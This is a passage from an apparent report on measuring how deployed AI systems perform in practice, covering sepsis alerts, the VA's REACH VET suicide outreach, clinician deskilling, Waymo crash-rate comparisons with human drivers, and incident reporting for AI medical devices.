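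The alert may also have added mild cases to the sepsis count, because researchers usually infer a suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt. In San Diego, the number of sepsis patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If all the extra patients were mild cases who would have survived anyway, that alone would have lowered the death rate to about 9.3%. Winter infections could also explain the rise, and organ-failure scores stayed steady, which is some evidence against there being many more mild cases.

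Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues had no comparison group from the same months, though they report that no other improvement project was under way. They also found that 53.4% of patients received the full set of recommended sepsis care, compared with a projected 48.4%, which could plausibly explain a benefit.

### Answered and unanswered alerts

When an alert system covers every patient, comparing the alerts that staff acted on with those they didn't can overstate the system's effect. Nurses call doctors about patients who look infected, and doctors would probably treat those patients sooner even without an alert. In San Diego, for example, patients got antibiotics sooner if the nurse responded to the alert by saying she would call the doctor. For an 80-year-old man with a typical history, the estimated wait was 7.7 hours, compared with 14.5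 if the nurse suspected no infection.

The main study of TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, has the same difficulty. The system monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. In 2022 Adams and colleagues analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for how ill they were.

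A useless alert could produce a similar gap. Suppose it goes off for 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis, of whom 10% die, and 1,000 with puzzling symptoms, of whom 20% die. Clinicians quickly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the puzzling ones. The death rate is then 13.3% among patients whose alerts were quickly confirmed and 17.5% among the rest. Statistical adjustment removes this bias only if the records show what made a case puzzling. Staff on an overstretched ward may also be slow both to answer alerts and to provide other care. The bias can also make an alert look less useful than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients most likely to die.

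Even without bias, the comparison would show only the value of answering an alert quickly, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know what would happen without it. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) chose not to combine the TREWS and COMPOSER results in their review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, because the two studies estimate different things. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the TREWS study as a trial that showed reduced mortality, which is a stronger claim than the study's design can support.

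### Switching on one hospital at a time

A group of hospitals can get better evidence by introducing the system at one site after another. Researchers can then compare each site before and after the introduction, and compare it with the sites still waiting in the same months. Assigning the order at random makes this a randomised trial, known as a stepped-wedge trial. If managers choose the order, researchers have to assume that the early sites were not already improving faster than the late ones.

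Kaiser Permanente introduced its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals in this way, though not in random order. Every hour the software estimates how likely a ward patient is to deteriorate, from sepsis or any other cause, and nurses working remotely review the scores. Taj and colleagues report that patients whose score crossed the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days at hospitals with the system than at those without it (interval 10% to 22%), which corresponds to three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. Because the study selected patients by score rather than diagnosis, a few extra diagnoses of mild cases could not lower the death rate as they might have in San Diego.

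Recent reviews have found little evidence of this kind. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts in emergency care had measured what happened once the alert was in use. Taj and colleagues searched up to May 2026 and found nine studies of AI systems in live use in general adult medicine. Four reported fewer deaths, but three of those were the non-randomised studies of TREWS, COMPOSER and Kaiser's system. The randomised trials of sepsis alerts mainly showed that patients got antibiotics sooner.

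### Outreach to veterans at risk of suicide

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) launched its suicide prevention programme, REACH VET, nationwide in 2017, so no region was left as a comparison group. Every month a model uses medical records to estimate each patient's risk of suicide and identifies the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest risk. Clinicians then review these patients' care and contact them to offer more help.

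*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk with patients just below that cut-off, in the rest of the top 0.3%. The second group was at lower risk to begin with, so the researchers also ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to find out who would have been in each group before the programme existed.

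This allows a difference-in-differences calculation, which is the change in the group that got the programme minus the change in the group that did not. The table shows suicides within six months of a patient entering each group.

| | Before the programme | During the programme | Change per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% (contacted during the programme) | 92 of 36,602 (251 per 100,000) | 84 of 30,288 (277 per 100,000) | +26 |
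| Next 0.2% (not in the programme) | 86 of 47,110 (183 per 100,000) | 60 of 38,515 (156 per 100,000) | −27 |

The estimated effect is 26 − (−27), or 53 more suicides per 100,000 patients. The interval runs from about 40 fewer to 150 more, so chance could easily explain the increase. The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

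That assumption failed for suicide attempts. Patients often enter the top group because of a recent crisis, such as an attempt or a hospital admission, and many then improve whatever care they receive. This regression to the mean affects the top group more than the next one, so McCarthy and colleagues calculated the same difference for the years before the programme and subtracted it, which gives a triple difference.

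During the programme, the share of top-group patients with a recorded attempt fell by 10 percentage points between the six months before they were flagged and the six months after. In the next group, it fell by 4 points. Before the programme, the corresponding falls were 7 and 3 points. The triple difference is (10 − 4) − (7 − 3), or 2 points. A simple before-and-after study of the top group would have put the programme's effect at 10 points.

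The estimate grew to 5 points after adjustment for age and sex. This change is surprisingly large because the groups differed little in either, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Small differences in earlier trends also remained. However, staff in closer contact with patients may record more of the patients' attempts, which would hide some of the benefit.

The programme was also associated with slightly more completed appointments, fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and more new safety plans, which set out what a patient will do in a crisis. Outpatient mental health visits and deaths did not clearly change. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the follow-up to two years and again found no clear effect on suicide. The relative risk was 1.25 after one year (interval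 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 after two (0.68 to 1.24). They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, five times as many as they had.

A modest reduction in deaths is therefore still possible. Dent and colleagues also suggest that outreach may work less well for the people most likely to die, who are more often men, tend to be older and use more lethal methods than those who survive an attempt. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* (2025) found that the model had missed 98.1% of VA patients who died by suicide, so even if outreach saved every patient the model flagged, it would prevent only about 2% of these deaths.

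### When a correct prediction looks like a false alarm

If a hospital checks the accuracy of an alert already in use by counting how many flagged patients became seriously ill, it will count every alert that led to successful treatment as a false alarm.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone treats them early. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table shows what the hospital would record if treatment after an alert prevented none, half or 90% of the deteriorations among flagged patients.

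| | None prevented | Half prevented | 90% prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| All patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 | 28 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Share of deteriorations the model seems to catch | 80% | 67% | 29% |

The model is equally good in all three cases, but its measured accuracy falls as its benefit rises. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might switch off a system that was preventing 72 deteriorations. Retraining the model on these records could also do harm, because the new version would predict little risk for patients with these warning signs.

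This makes some monitoring results hard to interpret. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model that predicted which heart-failure patients would be readmitted to hospital. It ranked patients fairly well, but most of those it flagged as high-risk were not readmitted. But if care teams were already acting on the flags, some of these apparent errors may have been readmissions they prevented.

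A prediction can also make itself come true. Suppose a model predicts that 100 unconscious patients will die even with full treatment, when 20 of them would recover with it. If doctors believe the prediction and withdraw treatment from all 100, those 20 die too, and the model's measured accuracy is 100% instead of 80%.

A milder form of this problem can affect studies of sepsis alerts. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they had signs of organ failure and staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts staff to do both, it can look correct partly because it helped create the diagnosis. At all four sites, the second Epic model was sending alerts while the first ran silently, so this effect could have made only the second look better. Sepsis was about as common as it had been historically, which suggests that any such effect was small.

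*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) treats the feedback as a problem of causal inference, since the hospital needs to know what would have happened to flagged patients without the alert. The most direct test is to withhold some alerts at random. If the hospital in the table withheld one alert in ten, about 8 of the 20 patients affected would deteriorate. This would give the true rate of 40%, but with an interval from 19% to 64%. If treatment prevents 90% of deteriorations, about seven of those eight patients would be harmed because their alerts were withheld. Running a new model silently before launch is easier to justify, as is withholding alerts only for patients near the threshold, where the benefit is most doubtful.

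Causal models use ordinary records instead. They estimate the risk without treatment from flagged patients who were not treated, adjusting for recorded differences between them and treated patients. This becomes impossible if staff treat nearly every flagged patient. The estimate is also misleading if staff leave patients untreated for reasons that are not in the records, as in the comparison of answered and unanswered alerts.

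An easier option is to monitor treatment as well as accuracy. If accuracy falls but flagged patients get no more treatment than before, and get it no sooner, prevention probably doesn't explain the fall and the model probably has a problem. If treatment has increased, either could explain the fall, and the hospital has to compare outcomes for all its patients, flagged or not, with those of a comparison group.

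### Loss of skill

An AI system can also change how well people do the task without it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared the later examinations done without the software to those from the three months before it arrived. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one growth that could turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced.

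Critics of this simple before-and-after comparison have pointed to other things that changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the total number of examinations, with and without the software, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have found fewer growths because they were busier. The study also included no centres that never had the software, which would have shown whether detection was falling anyway. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have been less attentive on days without the software, which would still be bad for patients.

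If the effect is real, it also complicates later studies of the software. After the centres introduced the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations that used it and 22.4% of those that didn't. Chance could explain that difference, but anyone who saw only those two figures might conclude that the software helped. Both are below the 28.4% from before it was introduced. A trial that begins after staff have come to rely on a tool can therefore exaggerate its benefit. The Penda trial may instead have understated the benefit of AI Consult, because some clinicians in the comparison group had probably already learned from it.

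### Monitoring at Stanford's hospitals

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of checks that Stanford Health Care uses to monitor its AI systems. System integrity checks cover downtime, errors and side effects of changes to other hospital software. Performance checks test whether a system remains accurate as patients and medical practice change. Impact checks assess whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. Each system's monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if a measure changes and what they should do. Monitoring may lead Stanford to update or retire the system.

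One system with such a plan looks for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. As described in Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*, staff ask flagged patients about symptoms, and those with symptoms may go to a vascular clinic for a test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and arm. Feedback is a small problem here because the test comes before any treatment. But patients the model doesn't flag aren't sent for the test, so the results can't show how many cases it misses.

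Impact takes the most resources to measure of the three, because the hospital has to link predictions to what later happened to patients. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring may strain hospitals with limited resources, and that departments may disagree about what counts as success. Many other institutions do much less. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), an interview study, reports that most institutions or research groups used improvised methods. One hospital informatics chief said that "about five years ago, we weren't monitoring anything". A physician at another health system said that staff there start using a tool and later check whether its performance still matches the published figures. If staff have been acting on the tool's predictions, that check can make it seem to be failing even when it is useful.

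## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Researchers compare driverless taxis with a human benchmark, the crash rate of people driving in the same places. They can't compare periods before and after deployment, as they could with sepsis alerts in hospitals, because a driverless taxi service has no earlier period when people drove its taxis. Nobody runs a matching fleet of the same taxis with human drivers either.

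Studies of emergency braking can do without mileage by using control crashes, which are of a type the braking shouldn't affect. But software that does all the driving may affect every type of crash. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues conclude in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the method probably doesn't suit driverless cars. They work for Waymo, which publishes the mileage needed to calculate crash rates instead.

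### Building a human benchmark

The human crash rate usually combines police crash reports with government estimates of miles driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* ranks comparisons with this rate above raw incident counts, provided the human data are comparable to the fleet's.

A comparison can also go wrong by counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for a driverless fleet. Waymo points out that in 2022 the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would appear to crash nearly 80% more often.

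Crash rates vary widely within a city, so a fair comparison has to account for where the cars drive. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco that started in areas where people crashed less than the county average. After its commercial launch, it did more of its driving in dense districts, and the human crash rate where it drove was over 30% above the county average. A fixed county benchmark would have made the cars look worse when only their routes had changed. Waymo now divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by its own mileage there.

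Researchers also have to match road type, vehicle type and year. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. Teoh and colleagues also excluded freeways but included all vehicle types, because passenger vehicles account for over 90% of urban miles. They used the same years for driverless cars and human drivers, although the official mileage is not always reliable. Around San Francisco, the human crash rate fell from 2.72 per million miles in 2023 to 2.03 in 2024, mostly because the estimate of miles driven rose by 29%, while crashes fell by only 4%. The rise in estimated mileage may be due to a data error or a change in how the state reports mileage.

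### What companies have to report

The definition of a crash is the hardest thing to match when comparing driverless cars with human drivers. People usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and even then they often don't. By one national estimate, police never hear of about a third of injury crashes and more than half of all crashes.

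Companies with automated vehicles have had to report far more. In 2021 NHTSA issued its Standing General Order, which covers any crash on a public road if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. For driverless systems, the order originally covered any property damage, however minor, and companies reported cars that had scraped their undercarriages while turning into a parking lot.

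NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) narrowed this from 16 June 2025. Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deploys, or, for driverless systems, a vehicle needs a tow. They report other driverless crashes monthly, and only if one of these is true:

- the damage probably exceeds $1,000
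- the automated car was the only vehicle involved
- the automated car struck another vehicle or an object.

Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes one kind of crash that companies no longer have to report, in which another vehicle hits a driverless car and does less than $1,000 of damage, with no other serious consequence. They still have to report such a crash if the driverless car does the hitting. Suppose a fleet has 100 of these minor crashes a year, and another vehicle does the hitting in 80 of them. Under the old rule the company would report all 100, and its own cars would have done the hitting in 20% of the reported crashes. Under the new rule it would report only 20, and its own cars would have done the hitting in all of them. Anyone comparing a year under each rule would see far fewer crashes and apparently much worse driving, although nothing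 had changed on the road.

The amendment also ended the requirement for multiple companies to report the same crash, and removed the zip code from the form. NHTSA restored the zip code that September. It has since asked to continue the collection for three more years, and its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe no further change to the thresholds. The order still doesn't require companies to report mileage, because NHTSA uses the order to look for defects. That may change, since the Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule that would identify metrics for tracking the safety of automated vehicles.

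### The RAVE checklist

To address these mismatches, *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) gives 15 recommendations for comparing automated vehicles with a benchmark. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist recommends that researchers make crashes and mileage comparable between the two, and where they can't remove a bias, test how much it matters or let it count against the automated car. It also advises them to describe the fleet, document every choice, and be cautious when drawing conclusions about severe crashes from minor ones.

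Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers should report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash where people drive 750,000, and another drives 500,000 where people drive 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

Seven of the checklist's 15 authors worked for companies developing automated vehicles, four of them at Waymo. Two others, Teoh and Kidd, work for IIHS and later made their own comparison of Waymo with human drivers. A draft international standard now builds on the checklist. It does not prescribe a particular benchmark, so two studies can follow it and get quite different results.

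### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 records filed under the general order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported Cruise's crashes, and Waymo's contractor also reported some of Waymo's. Removing these left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also excluded two that were described in too little detail to judge, which left 736.

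The three researchers read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known brand. An airbag deployment always counted, but a tow did not, because a light knock to a sensor can leave a driverless car unable to continue. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To be cautious, they counted every "maybe" as a "yes", giving 159 crashes. Waymo had 89 of these, 64 of them without a human driver.

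The ratio of 0.32 given earlier comes from those 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. It means the driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. This result depends heavily on leaving out the minor incidents.

| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Ratio to the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 1.83 |
| Police-reportable, including "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 0.32 |
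| Police-reportable, "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Comparing all of Waymo's crashes, including scrapes that people would not report, with only reported human crashes would make Waymo's rate look 83% higher. If half of human crashes go unreported, the full human rate is about 8.1 per million miles, slightly above Waymo's 7.4. Even this comparison is biased against Waymo, whose sensors detect contact that a person might not notice or bother to mention in a survey.

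The judgement about which incidents people would report is subjective, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. Waymo would have had 203 crashes at the human rate, so the researchers would have to have misjudged 139 (45%) of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they left out.

They also checked their judgements against the federal records, which showed signs of police involvement in 68% of the "yes" incidents, 42% of the "maybes" and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their method was conservative, but the percentages don't quite support that. Across all 736 incidents, they imply about 180 with police involvement, more than the 159 the researchers counted. Applying the same percentages to Waymo's driverless incidents gives about 83 crashes and a ratio of 0.41. Police may also take more interest in a driverless car than in an ordinary one, so 0.41 may be too high. Either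 way, Waymo's rate remains well below the human one.

The results differ by city. The intervals below come from the numbers of crashes.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 million | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.17 to 0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 million | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.96) |
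| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 million | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.64) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.26 to 4.14) |

The Phoenix comparison may favor Waymo slightly, because Arizona requires people to report crashes with only $300 of damage, which raises the reported human crash rate. Los Angeles also counts for much more in the pooled human rate than it does in Waymo's miles. Weighting each city by its share of Waymo's miles changes the overall ratio only from 0.32 to 0.33.

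The choice of benchmark probably explains San Francisco's modest 35% reduction more than the cars' performance does. Waymo drove mainly in the city itself, but the human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Teoh and colleagues chose the urban area because its boundaries are easy to define and official mileage is available for it.

### Other ways of matching the crashes

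Waymo's own researchers avoid having to judge which crashes people would report by counting only more serious ones, which are easier to identify in both sets of records. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues analysed 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Waymo had significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag-deployment crashes and serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less common (interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

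For injury crashes, Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68 to account for the estimated 32% that are not reported to police, which raises the rate by 47%. The correction is reasonable, but it comes from national data, and underreporting may differ between cities. According to Waymo's latest figures, which cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the correction, the difference would be about 74%. The rate of airbag crashes was also 82% below the human rate, which was not corrected for underreporting.

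San Francisco had the smallest reduction in all crashes in the earlier figures, but it has the largest reduction in injury crashes in these newer ones. Waymo estimates that reduction at 90%, based on a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27 for the wider region. Correcting for underreporting raises that to 1.87, and Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 would then be 64% lower. Waymo's cell-by-cell benchmark more closely matches where its cars drive, so 90% is probably closer to the truth, but the choice of area alone can change the estimate by more than 20 percentage points. Austin no longer looks like an exception, with 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles.

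Rear-end collisions have fallen least. They account for about 17% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance, but nearly half of those that Waymo had. Waymo's figures, like those from IIHS, include crashes that other drivers caused, and software has a limited ability to avoid being hit by a driver who doesn't stop in time.

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on liability claims, in which someone seeks payment from the other side's insurer for damage or injury. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and the second 25 million. The second also used a benchmark of newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, to test whether Waymo's advantage came only from having modern vehicles.

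| Liability claims, 25 million miles | Compared with all human-driven cars | Compared with newer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than cars in general. Vehicle age therefore explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage. Liability claims depend partly on blame, which may be why the reduction in claims is larger than the reduction in police-reportable crashes, where the other vehicle usually hit the Waymo.

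The methods all give Waymo's cars a much lower crash rate than human drivers in the same cities. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction without correcting for underreporting, close to the 82% Waymo found with the correction. This agreement makes it unlikely that one mistake in the human data explains the result, but the studies could still share an error because they all concern the same cars and rely on the same company's mileage.

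### Objections to the comparison

Of the 64 Waymo vehicles in police-reportable crashes, 31 had nobody inside, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver who can get hurt. Six of the empty cars were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 occupied ones. If the empty cars' crashes had led to injuries as often as the others, the total would rise from 21 to about 29, and the reduction in such crashes would shrink from 75% to 66%. The lack of occupants therefore explains only part of the reduction. It doesn't affect the airbag result, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

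Having fewer people in the cars can be a real benefit to the public, unless empty taxis add a lot of traffic. At Waymo's latest injury-crash rates, its cars could drive about five and a half miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before the total number of injury crashes rose. This assumes the extra traffic doesn't make other drivers crash more often.

Including drunk, tired and distracted drivers in the benchmark makes sense for measuring how driverless taxis affect road safety now, because they are part of the traffic. But many people would expect a machine to match a sober, attentive driver. Scanlon and colleagues describe an attempt by Goodall to estimate a "model driver" rate. He used studies that record people's everyday driving to work out how much less often they crash when sober, rested, attentive and cautious, then lowered the general crash rate accordingly. A direct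 comparison would require knowing how many miles people drive sober and drunk in each city, which nobody records. Careful drivers would have to crash 68% less often than the average driver for good driving alone to account for the IIHS result.

A passenger in a driverless taxi might otherwise have ridden with a professional driver, so ride-hailing drivers would be another useful benchmark. Waymo says there is no public data on these drivers' mileage and crashes that covers enough types of crash.

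Nobody has fully matched Waymo's driving with human driving for speed or time of day. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. No Waymo crash happened on a road with a limit above 45 mph, but at least 20% of human crashes did. Removing all those human crashes while keeping the human mileage unchanged would be a severe test, and it would raise the ratio only from 0.32 to 0.39. Differences in time of day may instead make Waymo's cars look worse than they are. People crash more often per mile late at night, and 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes. If Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than people do, the human benchmark is too low. The official mileage figures are annual averages, so they can't show whether it does.

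Waymo voluntarily publishes its own mileage figures. Its rate would equal the human rate in the IIHS study if it had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. An exaggeration that large seems unlikely, but regular independent audits would be better than relying on that assumption. Companies also write the crash reports. NHTSA can seek fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, and it reached a consent order with Cruise after the company failed to fully report a pedestrian crash. For serious injuries, Waymo also requests the police reports, which provide some outside check on severity.

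A crash rate leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo's current comparison also covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow.

### Cruise, Zoox and Tesla

Waymo's results don't show that other companies' cars are safe, because each company has its own software, sensors and operating domain. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to publish its driverless mileage.

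Cruise had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS data, nearly all of them in 2023. It would have needed to drive about 10 million miles to match the pooled human rate, or about 17 million to match the lower rate around San Francisco, where most of the crashes happened. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023.

Zoox had 53 incidents, of which 10 were police-reportable. That share is about the same as Waymo's, but it doesn't measure how often Zoox's cars crash. Only Waymo and Cruise reported incidents with no human driver in the car, so the data provide almost no information about Zoox's driverless service. Tesla launched its robotaxi service in 2025, after the study period. Its collision rates for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) come from cars with a driver ready to take over, so they can't be used as driverless rates.

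Companies could fix this quickly by publishing their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report it by month and location, with driverless miles separate from supervised ones. They also want one record per crash and standard codes for damage, because reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

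### Comparing crashes without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the kinds of crashes cars have rather than how often they crash, so it can include companies that don't publish mileage. Jang used a language model to sort company reports into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison covered 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, 576 of them with no human driver on board.

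Two types of crash made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang used. The driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 0.19 to 0.56 times for single-vehicle crashes. The single-vehicle result is more reliable because the model tended to put too many crashes in that category, which probably made the difference look smaller than it was. Jang couldn't check the turning category directly.

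A smaller share of crashes doesn't necessarily mean a lower rate per mile. Suppose single-vehicle crashes are 20% of human drivers' crashes and 5% of a driverless fleet's. If the fleet has four times as many crashes per mile overall, it has just as many single-vehicle crashes per mile as human drivers do. The mileage studies rule this out for Waymo, but it remains possible for other companies.

Jang also compared how often driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit them from behind. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.121 (interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about one to eight, compared with one to one for people. Scanlon and colleagues consider this method unsuitable because driverless cars might brake in ways that make others hit them more often. Teoh and colleagues' mileage data suggest otherwise for Waymo, whose cars were hit from behind 0.60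 times as often per mile as human-driven ones. Multiplying 0.121 by 0.60 gives 0.07, close to the 0.09 that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo's cars hitting the vehicle ahead.

That match is useful because company descriptions can mislead a reader about who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. Jang therefore based his ratio on the points of contact. Teoh and colleagues relied on the descriptions, so their figure needed this kind of check, although human readers may be harder to mislead than the model.

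The federal data can mislead in other ways. Waymo records "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise recorded a remote operator, so a researcher who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies combined. Tows are a poor measure of severity because companies collect cars that can't resume driving, whatever the damage. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

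Without Waymo, the rear-end ratio was 0.143, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. That still suggests the other driverless cars were hit from behind more often than they hit the vehicle ahead. But nearly all of those cars belonged to Cruise, so the result is weak evidence about Zoox or Tesla.

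## Incident reports and what can be inferred from them

Crash reports without mileage can't give a crash rate, but a single incident report can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to measure. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes people whose home heart monitors showed a normal rhythm while they were having a heart attack. Some users trusted the result and delayed getting help. The monitors were not meant to detect heart attacks, so testing how well they read heart rhythms would not have revealed this problem. A few such reports are enough to justify a clearer warning without waiting for a trial.

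*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favours adverse-event reporting for AI partly because it uncovers unforeseen hazards like this one. The report also expects such reporting to narrow the gap between what companies and governments know.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reports is the product of four quantities:

reports = exposure × true incident rate × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported

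Suppose a company sells software that recommends insulin doses. In its second year, more hospitals use it, and an update halves the rate of dangerous recommendations. After a news story, staff watch the software more closely and report more of what they see.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doses recommended | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Dangerous recommendations per 100,000 doses | 20 | 10 |
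| Dangerous recommendations | 200 | 250 |
| Noticed by staff | 100 (50%) | 150 (60%) |
| Reported, out of those noticed | 30 (30%) | 60 (40%) |

Suppose an AI system recommends drug doses, and in its second year incident reports double although the risk per dose halves. Dividing the reports by the number of doses would only partly correct the trend, because reports per 100,000 doses fall from 3.0 to 2.4, a drop of 20% rather than 50%. This rate would show the true trend only if staff noticed and reported the same share of incidents each year. The company could check that by having experts review a random sample of doses, but in the second year they would find only one dangerous recommendation in every 10,000 doses they reviewed.

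### Reports on AI medical devices

The main US source of incident reports on medical devices is the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, or MAUDE, run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. They usually have 30 days to report, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect public health. Hospitals must also report, and patients and clinicians can choose to.

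In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) searched for incident reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. About 91% described malfunctions and 9% injuries. Two products, a system for identifying bacteria and a home blood glucose meter, accounted for 63% of the reports. The paper also states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, but the top four product types in its breakdown account for only 82%.

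These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Their manufacturers may report more diligently, and some of the glucose meter reports describe users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Many reports contain too little information to show what went wrong. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. Two were classified as deaths, both among users of the glucose meter, but neither report linked the death to the device. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports and found that 25% might have involved the AI and another 35% had too little information to tell.

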